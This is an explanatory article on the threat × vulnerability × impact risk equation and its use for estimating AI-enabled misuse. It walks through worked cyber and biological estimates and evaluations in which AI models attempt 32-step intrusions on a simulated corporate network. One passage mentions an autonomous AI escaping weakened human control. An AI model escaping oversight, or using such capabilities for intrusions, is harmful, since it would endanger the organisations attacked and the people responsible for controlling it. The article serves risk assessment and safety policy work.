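# Uses and limits of the threat, vulnerability and impact equation for AI-enabled harms

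## The equation and the meaning of its terms

Security analysts use the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact to estimate how much harm to expect from deliberate attacks. Threat is the likelihood that someone attempts a harmful act, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and impact is the harm that follows if it does. The formula spread through the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when officials had to decide which cities, ports and power stations to protect with limited money. Many official documents use "consequence" to mean the same thing as "impact".

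Since about 2020, analysts have applied this approach to artificial intelligence, especially language models. These are AI models trained mainly on text and code, including those that use tools and act over many steps. The harms include those that people cause with the help of AI, such as fraud or computer intrusions, and those that would come from AI systems acting on their own. In both cases, analysts ask which term of the equation the AI changes and how far the risk moves from its baseline, the level it would have without the model.

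### Each term as a quantity

In everyday speech a threat is a person or a group, and a vulnerability is a weakness such as an unlocked door. Neither is a quantity that can be multiplied, so the *Risk Lexicon*, the official glossary of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010), gives both words a second meaning for use in calculations. It defines a threat as a person, entity, action or natural occurrence with the potential to cause harm, but adds that analysts who calculate the risk of an attack generally estimate threat as the likelihood that an adversary attempts one. A vulnerability is a feature that leaves a target open to exploitation, and in a calculation it is the likelihood that an attack succeeds, given an attempt. Consequence is the effect of an event, which analysts commonly measure in human, economic, mission and psychological terms.

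| Term | In words | As a quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | How likely it is that someone or something attempts a harmful act | Attempts per year | 0.1 |
| Vulnerability | How likely an attempt is to succeed, given the target's weaknesses and defences | Probability from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Impact | The harm done if the attempt succeeds | Dollars, deaths or another unit of harm per success | $50 million |
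| Risk | The harm to expect over a stated period | Harm per year | $1 million |

For example, a company might expect one serious attempt on its payment system every ten years, or 0.1 attempts a year. One attempt in five would succeed, at a cost of $50 million. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every fifty years. Multiplying that by $50 million gives $1 million a year. This is the long-run average, which statisticians call the expected loss. In most years the company would lose nothing, and in a rare year it would lose $50 million.

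Henry Willis and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out the reasoning behind the product in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005). In shortened notation their equation reads as follows, where A stands for an attack, D for the attack doing damage, P for a probability and E for an average, and the upright bar means "given that":

Risk = P(A) × P(D | A) × E(amount of damage | A and D)

Threat is the probability that an attack occurs, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and impact is the average damage if it succeeds. Multiplying threat by vulnerability gives the probability of a successful attack. Because the damage is zero when no attack occurs or an attack fails, multiplying that probability by impact gives the average damage over all cases, including the many in which there is no damage.

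RAND measures threat as a probability over a period, such as the annual probability that someone attacks a city's football stadium with a radiological weapon. The number of attempts per year is a slightly different measure. For rare attacks, the two are nearly equal. If attempts arrive independently at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 9.5%. For common attacks, they differ more, because a probability cannot exceed one, while a bank may face hundreds of attempted frauds a year. Counting attempts works for both rare and common attacks.

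An attack often has to pass several barriers, so vulnerability can be broken down into the probability of passing each one. In one DHS example, staff fail to stop an attack with probability 0.1, and security equipment fails to stop it with probability 0.3. The attack succeeds only if both fail, so its probability of success is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Multiplying is valid here because a failure by the staff does not change the probability that the equipment fails. An attack chain is a sequence of steps that must all succeed.

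RAND points out that treating risk as an expected loss lets an analyst compare the injuries expected each year from explosives at an airport and at an electrical substation, and add up the risks from different attacks and targets if those risks are independent. They are not always independent. A nuclear attack on a city, for example, would change the risk to everything else within reach of the explosion. The analyst can also use expected loss to work out what a defence is worth. Suppose new controls at the company cost $300,000 a year and cut vulnerability from 0.2 to 0.1. This halves the expected loss, saving $500,000 a year. If the manager distrusts the figure of 0.1 attempts a year, they can instead calculate how frequent attempts must be for the controls to pay for themselves. The answer is more than 0.06 a year, or about one every seventeen years. DHS calls this break-even analysis,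 and it suits security problems well because threat is usually the number people know least about.

The average also doesn't distinguish a rare, extreme loss from a likelier, smaller one. An attack that has one chance in 10,000 of happening and succeeding each year, and would cost $10 billion, has the same expected loss as the company's payment problem, $1 million a year, although the company could survive the payment problem and perhaps not the attack. RAND acknowledged this difficulty, citing the risk analyst Yacov Haimes, who holds that the expected value often misrepresents the risk of rare and extreme events. It still used the average, partly for simplicity and partly because estimates of the extremes depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions when there is little historical data.

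The equation gives a separate result for each kind of harm, and combining the results takes a judgement about values. RAND compares a crowded business district with an industrial park that refines petroleum. An attack on either might cost the same amount of money, but an attack on the business district would probably kill more people. Someone who cares only about deaths will place most of the risk in the business district, while someone who gives more weight to the economy will divide it more evenly.

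This arithmetic needs real quantities. Many organisations instead multiply ordinal scores, such as ratings from 1 to 5, which give an order but not an amount. The result is a score that has no meaning in dollars or lives.

### Threat as intent and capability

RAND holds that a threat requires both intent and capability. Intent is the will to cause the harm, and capability is the knowledge, skill, tools and resources needed to attempt it. A person who wants to black out a city but understands nothing about power grids has only intent, while an engineer who runs the grid and has no wish to harm it has only capability. The DHS glossary likewise distinguishes an adversary, who may have intent without capability, from a threat, which has both.

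*Converging Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) expresses threat as a smaller equation, Threat = Intent × Capability. The multiplication is looser here than in the main equation because intent and capability have no standard units. It means that both must be present. The threat term in the main equation is still the frequency of attempts, which analysts infer from what they know about who wants to attack and who can.

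Capability can also affect the other terms, since a skilled attacker succeeds more often and may do more damage. To avoid counting capability twice, the threat term should include only what a person needs to attempt the attack. Any skill beyond that belongs in the probability of success or the size of the harm. RAND's definitions make this separation easier because they fix the type of attack, the target and the period before anyone estimates the terms. A new tool that lets a group attempt a type of attack it couldn't attempt before adds a new threat, with its own vulnerability and impact. A tool that only makes a familiar attack work better raises the vulnerability to that attack.

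RAND considers threat probably the most uncertain of the terms. Analysts depend on intelligence reports, past attacks and expert opinion to judge attackers' motives and plans, and the experts often disagree. By contrast, engineers can test a wall or a lock and model how a chemical cloud drifts.

### If any term is zero, risk is zero

Because the equation multiplies its terms, the expected loss from attacks is zero if any term is zero, however large the others are. This happens if nobody attempts an attack, if every attempt fails, or if success would hurt no one. Willis, again for RAND, made the same point in written testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in 2008, stating that terrorism risk exists only when a person or group has both the capability and the intent to attack a vulnerable target, with consequences that matter to citizens.

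Because the equation multiplies its terms, the risk score is zero whenever any one of them is zero. A large city that no one wishes to attack therefore scores zero until a threat appears. If the terms were added instead, the city would score high even without a threat because it has many people and much infrastructure.

For the same reason, raising a term from zero differs from enlarging one that is already positive. If a new tool doubles the number of attempts on the company from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, the expected loss doubles from $1 million to $2 million. If there were no attempts before because no one knew how to make one, and the tool brings them to 0.1 a year, the expected loss rises from zero to $1 million, which can't be expressed as a percentage increase. A language model would have this second kind of effect if it gave a would-be attacker the one thing they lacked.

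However, true zeros are hard to establish. RAND notes that there may be terrorist groups about which little is known, so a threat that an analyst records as zero may instead be small. This error matters when the impact is very large. One attempt in a thousand years, with a 0.2 chance of success and a loss of $50 billion, gives an expected loss of $10 million a year.

### Where the equation came from

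The equation predates the war on terrorism, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that it may have first been used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. In the flood version, threat is the yearly chance that a river carries a given volume of water. Vulnerability covers how high the water rises and whether the levee holds, and consequence is the damage on the flood plain. Flood analysts have decades of river records and can check their predictions against real floods. Even so, the council reports that an uncertainty of a factor of three to ten, or more, is not unusual in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards.

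The formula entered US counterterrorism through a dispute over federal security grants to states and cities. *The Department of Homeland Security's Risk Assessment Methodology* (Congressional Research Service, 2007) describes how the method for allocating those grants changed. At first officials equated risk with population. In fiscal years 2004 and 2005 they added together threat, critical infrastructure and population density. The state grants also included guaranteed minimums, and in 2004 Wyoming received about $28 per resident from one programme while New York received about $4. In the same year, the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks called for aid based strictly on risks and vulnerabilities. From fiscal year 2006 DHS multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence.

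In practice, DHS soon departed from the formula. It found it hard to tell how vulnerability differed between places, and for 2007 it in effect set the term to one everywhere, which amounts to assuming that every attempt succeeds. The other components had fixed weights: 20% for threat, 40% for population, 20% for the economy, 15% for infrastructure and 5% for national security. These weights add up to 100%, which is odd for a formula whose terms are supposed to be multiplied.

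RAND's 2005 monograph contributed to this dispute by recommending that DHS define terrorism risk consistently as expected annual consequences, so that everyone would be debating the same quantity. *Guiding Resource Allocations Based on Terrorism Risk* (Willis, 2007), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, reviewed definitions of terrorism risk in connection with the city grants and the question of how much risk society should tolerate. By 2010 the DHS glossary described risk as "a function of" threats, vulnerabilities and consequences, wording that allows other ways of combining them.

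Training materials still use the plain product. *Definition of Risk*, a course page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes it as a widely used approach. Another FEMA lesson, on protecting buildings, explains how to reduce risk through each term. Police can arrest terrorists before they strike, owners can make a site less valuable as a target, and designers can harden it. The lesson recommends hardening for designers because they cannot control the other terms.

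In 2010, the National Research Council judged the three terms a suitable framework for breaking risk into its components. But it considered multiplying them an inadequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism, where a change in one term tends to change the others.

### Related formulas

Several other definitions of risk resemble this one. SP 800-30, the risk assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. Likelihood here covers both the chance that someone starts an attack and the chance that the attack does harm. In the company's case, it would be 0.02 a year, the product of threat and vulnerability.

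Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two risk analysts from nuclear engineering, proposed in 1981 that a risk is a list of answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each entry is a scenario with its own probability and consequence. Because the entries need not be averaged into one number, the $50 million loss and the $10 billion loss remain separate.

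Disaster researchers often express risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. Hazard is the flood or earthquake, exposure is the people and property in its path, and vulnerability is how badly it harms them. The formula has no term for intent because natural hazards have none. Its "vulnerability" also covers part of what a security analyst would count as impact, which often causes confusion between the two professions.

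### Adoption for AI

When OpenAI introduced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers assessed misuse with a version of likelihood and impact. They considered how the model might be used for harm, who might do so, and what incentives they would have. After the previous model's release in 2019, the researchers had seen people discuss misuse on forums about malware and fraud, but they had found few experiments and no successful deployments. Professional analysts told them that well-resourced groups, such as those with state backing, also showed no visible change. The researchers concluded that misuse by people with low or moderate skill was not an immediate threat, though more reliable models could change that. Almost all of the evidence concerned the threat term, and it was specific to the models and criminals of 2020.

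In 2024 Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy of RAND assessed the risks of AI in critical infrastructure for DHS, drawing on literature about smart cities. Their scenarios consisted of threats, vulnerabilities and consequences over the following ten years. NISO's summary of their work, *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)*, includes the forecast that AI would very likely still be "narrow" at the end of that decade. That forecast was soon out of date, as by May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was writing about general-purpose systems that write software, analyse scientific material and help people plan multi-step tasks.

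Government adopted the framework before it had the numbers to use in it. Federal agencies had to assess the risks of AI to the infrastructure sectors they oversee, and DHS wrote the guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit for Congress, found that the guidance did not call for agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how probable an attack was. Without those two measurements, an agency can describe a risk but cannot calculate an expected loss.

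*Converging Risks*, the May 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, uses the equation alongside three competing views of where AI is heading and two theories about accidents in complex systems. Manhattan Project scientists founded the Federation, a Washington think tank, in 1945. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work, and more than 300 people took part in the workshops behind it. The report covers biology, cyber operations, nuclear weapons and military uses of AI, with a chapter each on threat, vulnerability and consequence. It groups its policy proposals under a foundation and five "pillars", and a closing summary maps these onto the three terms.

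The Federation of American Scientists defines threat as the actors, intentions and capabilities that create pathways to harm. Vulnerability means the weaknesses in systems that let threats take effect. These systems include software, institutions, and teams of people and machines. Consequence means the outcomes, from local disruption to effects across whole societies, and it depends partly on how people respond. The Federation's shorter companion for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), summarizes threat as "who acts and why", vulnerability as where systems can fail, and consequence as what happens when they do. An analyst can use these definitions to sort facts under each term, but they don't include a method for quantifying them.

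The companion applies the equation to cyber attacks as an example. AI tools increase the threat by making intrusions faster and reducing the expertise they require, so people who already intend to attack become more capable. The vulnerabilities are complex digital systems and people who fall for messages tailored to them. Even a limited incident can have a wider impact if it spreads through connected systems or, in a crisis between states, raises the risk of escalation.

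*Converging Risks* uses polio to show how the terms work together. The disease once scored high on every term because the virus circulated widely, populations had little immunity, and infection could do severe harm. Vaccination campaigns sharply reduced vulnerability and, with it, the effective threat, so overall risk fell dramatically even though the virus still exists. The example illustrates the value of reducing a single term, but it doesn't fit the vocabulary exactly. A virus has no intent, so the formula Threat = Intent × Capability does not apply to it. Vaccination also lowered two terms at once, because immune people pass on less virus.

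The think tank uses the equation mainly because it helps policymakers choose which term to reduce. If they cannot remove a threat, they may still be able to reduce a vulnerability or limit the damage. The think tank gives the example of nuclear arms control. Hotlines and early-warning protocols made Washington and Moscow less vulnerable to misreading each other, and treaties such as New START limited the possible consequences by capping the size of arsenals, though the weapons and the rivalry remained. The equation also helps analysts follow a risk over time. For example, ransomware, malicious software that locks up data for payment, grew as attack tools became easier to obtain while many important systems stayed poorly defended. In the NotPetya attack of 2017, self-spreading software caused disruption far beyond its original target.

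According to the report, AI makes it harder to choose between the terms because it can affect all of them at once. It may strengthen attackers, add weak points to the systems that adopt it, and speed up events until people have little time to respond. If AI systems became highly autonomous, a weakness in human control over them could allow one to escape and become a new threat.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends treating its equation as "a heuristic, and not a literal equation", because the terms are not independent. Attackers adapt, defences shift the weak points, and the consequences of one attack can drive the next. RAND made a stronger claim in 2005, when the product of the terms was meant to be an actual number of deaths or dollars lost per year. A policymaker can use the Federation's 2026 report to see that a vaccine, a hotline and an arms treaty work on different parts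 of a risk without calculating such a number, but will need one to decide which of them should get the next million dollars.

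## What an AI model adds to the sum

The company with the payment system expects to lose $1 million a year (0.1 attempts × 0.2 probability of success × $50 million). Suppose criminals gain access to a language model that writes persuasive messages and helps with code. More people try, so attempts rise to 0.15 a year, and the probability that an attempt succeeds rises to 0.3. The loss from each success stays the same. The expected loss is now 0.15 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $2.25 million a year, so the AI model has added $1.25 million.

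Analysts call this added amount the marginal risk. Here T, V and I stand for threat, vulnerability and impact, with a subscript 1 for the world with the AI model and 0 for the world without it:

Marginal risk = (T₁ × V₁ × I₁) − (T₀ × V₀ × I₀)

The second product describes the same period without the AI model, and those conditions may differ from the years before the model's release. If criminals could get the same help from a rival's model, withdrawing this one would reduce the company's losses only slightly, even if those losses have grown a lot since the release.

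| Case | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Expected loss per year | Added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the AI model | 0.1 | 0.2 | $1 million | – |
| Only attempts rise | 0.15 | 0.2 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Only success rises | 0.1 | 0.3 | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Both rise | 0.15 | 0.3 | $2.25 million | $1.25 million |

Taken separately, the two changes add $0.5 million each. The remaining $0.25 million comes from their interaction, because the 0.05 extra attempts also have the extra 0.1 chance of success. The interaction matters when the company chooses a defence, because controls that bring the probability of success back to 0.2 would remove it along with the $0.5 million added by the higher probability, saving $0.75 million a year.

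### Three meanings of "create"

People who ask whether an AI model can create a threat, a vulnerability or an impact may mean any of three changes. One is raising a term from exactly zero, as when a new tool makes the first attempts possible. The added loss can then be stated as an amount but not as a percentage increase, because that would require dividing by a baseline of zero.

A term can also rise from negligible to significant. Suppose the company faced one attempt every 10,000 years, for an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and the AI model raises the rate to one every 10 years. That is an increase of 99,900%. But nobody can tell one attempt in 10,000 years from one in 100,000, and the lower baseline would make the increase 999,900%. The added loss is about $1 million a year in both cases. When baselines are very small, the difference in dollars or lives is therefore much more reliable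 than the percentage.

Finally, an AI model may add a scenario that was not on the analyst's list. A company's list may cover stolen passwords and deceived employees, but not an AI agent that starts moving money without instructions. Total risk is a sum over the listed scenarios, so it leaves this one out. An analyst can revise an estimate of zero when evidence arrives, but nobody has a reason to look for evidence about a scenario that isn't listed.

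Few people have tried to put numbers into the marginal-risk formula for advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, found little research with explicit risk estimates, and some publications that gave measures with little or no explanation of how they were derived.

### Paired scenarios

An early formal version came from biosecurity, in Walsh's (2024) *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*. The paper starts from a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence, much like Kaplan and Garrick's. It pairs each scenario with a second one that is identical except that the attacker uses AI. AI increases the risk if it raises the probability or the consequence without lowering the other by as much or more.

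As an illustration, Walsh divided a biological attack into five steps, from idea to delivery, and took numbers from an OpenAI experiment. In that experiment, 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks, half with a chatbot and the internet and half with the internet alone, and biosecurity experts scored the answers for accuracy from 0 to 10. Walsh used the scores as stand-ins for the probability of completing each step, drew from them 10,000 times and multiplied the five results each time. The average probability of completing the whole plan was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. For a hypothetical attack that would kill 100,000 people, this gives 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

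These figures are deaths per attempt, not deaths per year, because the calculation has no term for how often anyone tries. The scores are also weak substitutes for probabilities, as someone whose written answer earns four out of ten does not have a 40% chance of carrying out the step. Walsh acknowledged that developing a plan and executing it are distinct. OpenAI's researchers had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, yet the product more than tripled. Multiplication can turn small differences that may be partly noise into a large one. If the average value for a step rises from 0.35 to 0.44, the product of five steps rises from about 0.005 to about 0.017.

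Walsh kept the consequence the same in both scenarios, so the comparison assumes that AI has no effect on impact. A more dangerous pathogen might be harder to obtain, which would lower the probability of success, and it might provoke a stronger public health response, which would reduce the harm. Nobody can predict that response well. Walsh also saw no adequate evidence, in 2024, that AI could produce designs that conventional methods could not eventually produce.

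### Attack chains and alternative routes

An attack chain of any length works like the DHS example of staff and equipment, with one probability for each step:

V = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability that an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps will also complete that one. Defining p this way makes the formula exact even when the steps are related, for instance because a person skilled enough to finish one step is likely to finish the next.

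In the company's case, suppose an attacker has to enter the network (0.8), reach the payment system (0.5) and send the money before anyone stops the transfer (0.5), which gives a product of 0.2. If an AI model raises the probability of reaching the payment system to 0.75, the product becomes 0.3, as in the example above. If it makes entry certain instead, the product becomes 0.25. Improving a step with probability p can multiply the product by at most 1/p, so an AI model can add little at a step that attackers already find easy. At a step that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, it could raise the product up to a hundredfold.

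Some steps can be completed in more than one way. If an attacker can enter through a deceptive message with probability 0.6 or through a software flaw with probability 0.5, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

This assumes that the attacker can try both routes and that failing at one does not affect the other. An analyst who counts only one route will underestimate the chance of entry. Improving one route also has a smaller effect than it would if that route were the only one. For example, raising the chance of exploiting a software flaw from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the chance of entry only from 0.8 to 0.9.

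### A cyber estimate from 2026

The fullest public calculation of this kind comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. AI companies publish thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, but each words them differently. Anterola and colleagues wanted to express the thresholds for cyber and biological misuse in a common unit, and chose expected harm. (For automated AI research, which has no single path to harm, they measure the pace of progress instead.)

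They divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or enterprise ransomware. For each, they multiply N, the attempts per year, by P, the probability of success, and by h, the harm per success. The harm that AI adds is the total of the differences:

Added harm = sum over all pathways of [(N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI)]

Their baseline is $500 billion a year, an estimate of worldwide cybercrime damage with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers who produced it reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for security spending. The estimate includes the cost of defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

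They split the $500 billion among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, then estimated how much public access to Claude Mythos Preview would add. Anthropic announced this model, which is unusually good at hacking, in April 2026.

| Tier | Typical attacks | Baseline harm per year | Added by AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| 2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.25 billion |
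| 3 | Ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | Previously unknown flaws, attacks through suppliers | $60 billion | $0.24 billion |
| 5 | Attacks on critical infrastructure, national-scale intrusions | $30 billion | $0.01 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The phishing row in tier 1 illustrates the calculation. At baseline, 10% of 80 million attempts a year succeed, each causing $10,000 in harm, for a total of $80 billion. AI adds 16 million attempts (20% more), of which 12% succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Harm per success stays fixed on every pathway.

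This calculation covers only the extra attempts, so it assumes that only newcomers benefit from the AI model. The formula above would also count the better results of people who were already phishing. If they too reached 12%, phishing alone would add another $16 billion. Doing the same for all six pathways in tiers 1 to 3 would add $96.5 billion, more than the published total. In the company's case, leaving out existing attackers' better results would reduce the figure from $1.25 million to $0.75 million.

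Another assumption raises the figure. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit to defenders, who can use the same AI models to find flaws and block fraud. About 73% of the added harm is in tiers 1 and 2, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm in those tiers, the total would fall to about $43 billion, and if it prevented all of that harm, the total would fall to about $18 billion.

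The attempt volumes, pathway shares and success rates are all the researchers' own starting estimates, which they call "author-calibrated priors". They chose the ten baseline rows to add up to $500 billion. They acknowledge that cheap, common crime dominates the result because of how they divided that total. They also give single figures without carrying the uncertainty through to the final result.

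### Success on a simulated network

One success rate comes from a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

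Anterola and colleagues used a later result, six completions in ten attempts, and entered 0.60 as the success rate for both tier 3 pathways. With so few attempts, the 95% interval around that rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two attempts in ten. Using its rate instead reduces the total from $67.9 billion to $55.9 billion. Removing tier 3 leaves $49.9 billion, so most of the estimate does not depend on the simulated network.

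The test is also narrower than the success rate it is used to estimate. The AI model starts with access to the network, so the 0.60 doesn't account for the chance of getting in. The model also faces no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once it had access, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was unknown.

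Anterola and colleagues point out a conflict in their own numbers. When they multiply the probabilities for the steps of a tier 3 attack, they get 0.084, about a seventh of the 0.60 used in their tier 3 estimate. The step probabilities come from a ransomware scenario published in 2025 by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. That scenario describes attackers without AI who target small firms, so part of the gap is to be expected. The baseline table's 0.50 chance of success for attacks on large firms without AI is harder to explain. Replacing 0.60 with 0.084 would reduce the amount tier 3 adds from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

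Success also depends on how much the attacker spends. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per attempt, and results were still improving at that limit. AISI later put the cost of such an attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. At these prices, the number of attempts may come to depend more on computing budgets than on the number of criminals. Anterola and colleagues set extra attempts at 2% to 20% of the baseline, but acknowledge that this could be far too low if AI systems run attacks by themselves.

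The test results go out of date quickly. In July 2026, NIST reported that the leading US models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, while Kimi K3, from China, averaged 17 and finished one attempt in ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* described a newer version of Mythos that had completed all of AISI's simulated networks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the April models exceeded that pace too.

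For this reason, Anterola and colleagues do not tie their proposed threshold to the dollar estimate. They would require stronger safeguards once an AI model completes the full network at a rate distinguishable from zero, within a fixed budget and a preset number of attempts. They count a rate as distinguishable from zero if the lower end of its confidence interval is above zero. With their method, a single completion always meets that condition, so Kimi K3 would have crossed the threshold with its one success.

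### How release changes the total

The same AI model adds more harm if anyone can download it than if only its developer can use it. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's servers.

| Release | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
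| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Developer's own staff only | Near 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers is lowest for tier 1 attackers and highest for tier 5, because low-skilled criminals would rarely pass the checks, while a government could pose as a legitimate business.

The paper compares the totals with $1 billion a year, the amount of damage above which California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, counts harm as catastrophic. To keep the total below that threshold, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9 of its level under public access, or about 1.5%. The limit is about 7% with the low baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with the high baseline of $1 trillion. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimate adds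 up millions of mostly small crimes over a year.

The estimate for unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion at every baseline in the range. The estimate for vetted customers stays below $1 billion in every case, but this result is much less certain. The multipliers are the researchers' own guesses, and at the central baseline an error of a little more than threefold would push the estimate above $1 billion. Settling the matter would require measuring how often criminals pass identity checks, evade monitoring, get around refusals or steal accounts.

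AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, helps explain why downloadable models get a multiplier above 1. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody monitors them. The developer can also never withdraw the model, and an annual multiplier does not reflect that permanence. AISI also found that the best downloadable models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months earlier for most of 2025. Restricting a closed model may therefore limit the added harm only for the few months until a downloadable one catches up.

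### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same product for biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars and a chain of six stages. They give no values for the number of attempts or the harm, and no total. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that the observed rate is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the success rate of a whole chain, and the casualties are hypothetical. Crime surveys can eventually correct a wrong estimate of phishing, but an estimate for these biological attacks can't be checked against outcomes because there are none.

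They also lack a test comparable to the simulated network. They looked for one that covers the whole chain, that independent groups have validated, and on which AI models still have room to improve, but found none that met all three conditions. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge needed at the early stages, where some AI models already score near the maximum. Studies of how much AI helps people with laboratory work cover only part of the rest.

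The later stages depend mostly on overcoming physical obstacles and on hands-on skill. Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, a large gain in knowledge raises the overall chance of success only a little if someone who has the knowledge still almost always fails in the laboratory. Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on these later barriers. Some stages have alternative routes, so a calculation based on a single route understates the chance of success. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation may also be weakening the barriers.

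The proposed future threshold would apply when a simulation combining experts' estimates shows that AI has multiplied the probability of success by more than a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of the results. The gain would have to come from the stages that currently stop most people. Nobody has yet collected the estimates in the required form.

### Estimates from experts

The structure of these calculations comes from SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and a companion study applied it to cyber attacks. The method splits the threat term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year, because AI might attract new attackers or let existing ones work faster. The other two of its four factors are the probability of success and the damage per success.

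The baseline estimates each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on incident reports, historical rates and expert review. Because the baseline removes all AI, the difference between it and an estimate with AI measures the effect of AI in general rather than of one new product. As a check on the review, three of the twelve probabilities sent to one expert were falsified, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests the expert was paying attention, but it doesn't show that the other nine were right.

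To estimate the effect of AI, researchers connect the factors to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They show experts a task and ask what a factor would be if this were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a low value, a high value, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the low and high values. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. A computer simulation draws many combinations from the revised estimates and produces a range for the total.

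Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The one that they documented most fully concerns ransomware against small firms. They assume 10 criminal groups making 200 attempts a year each, with a 0.064 chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per success:

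10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this against criminals' earnings. If everyone in the trade earned as much per person as these groups, ransom payments worldwide would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis recorded $813 million for 2024, which is reasonably close.

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on this one scenario. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security experts. They considered the best AI available in October 2025 and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding one of these benchmarks, Cybench, because AI models already solved about 93% of it.

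The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It lowered the loss in state espionage and in ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the decrease may come from the method, because the experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes rare, very large losses.

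The researchers compared the factors' logarithms to find which factor changed most, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. The company's attempts and success probability both grew by a factor of 1.5, so on this measure each would account for half the increase, with no separate interaction left over. The number of attackers, the chance of success and the damage each contributed most in at least one of the nine scenarios, but attempts per attacker never did. The simulated experts explained that more attempts bring a greater risk of arrest and require infrastructure that criminals may not have.

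That ranking depends heavily on the simulated experts. In the ransomware scenario, where a comparison was possible, their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were up to 70% lower than the human estimates, so they may have understated attempts per attacker in particular. Their own answers were also very uncertain. For ransomware against small firms with the AI of October 2025, their total ranged from $8.8 million a year at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

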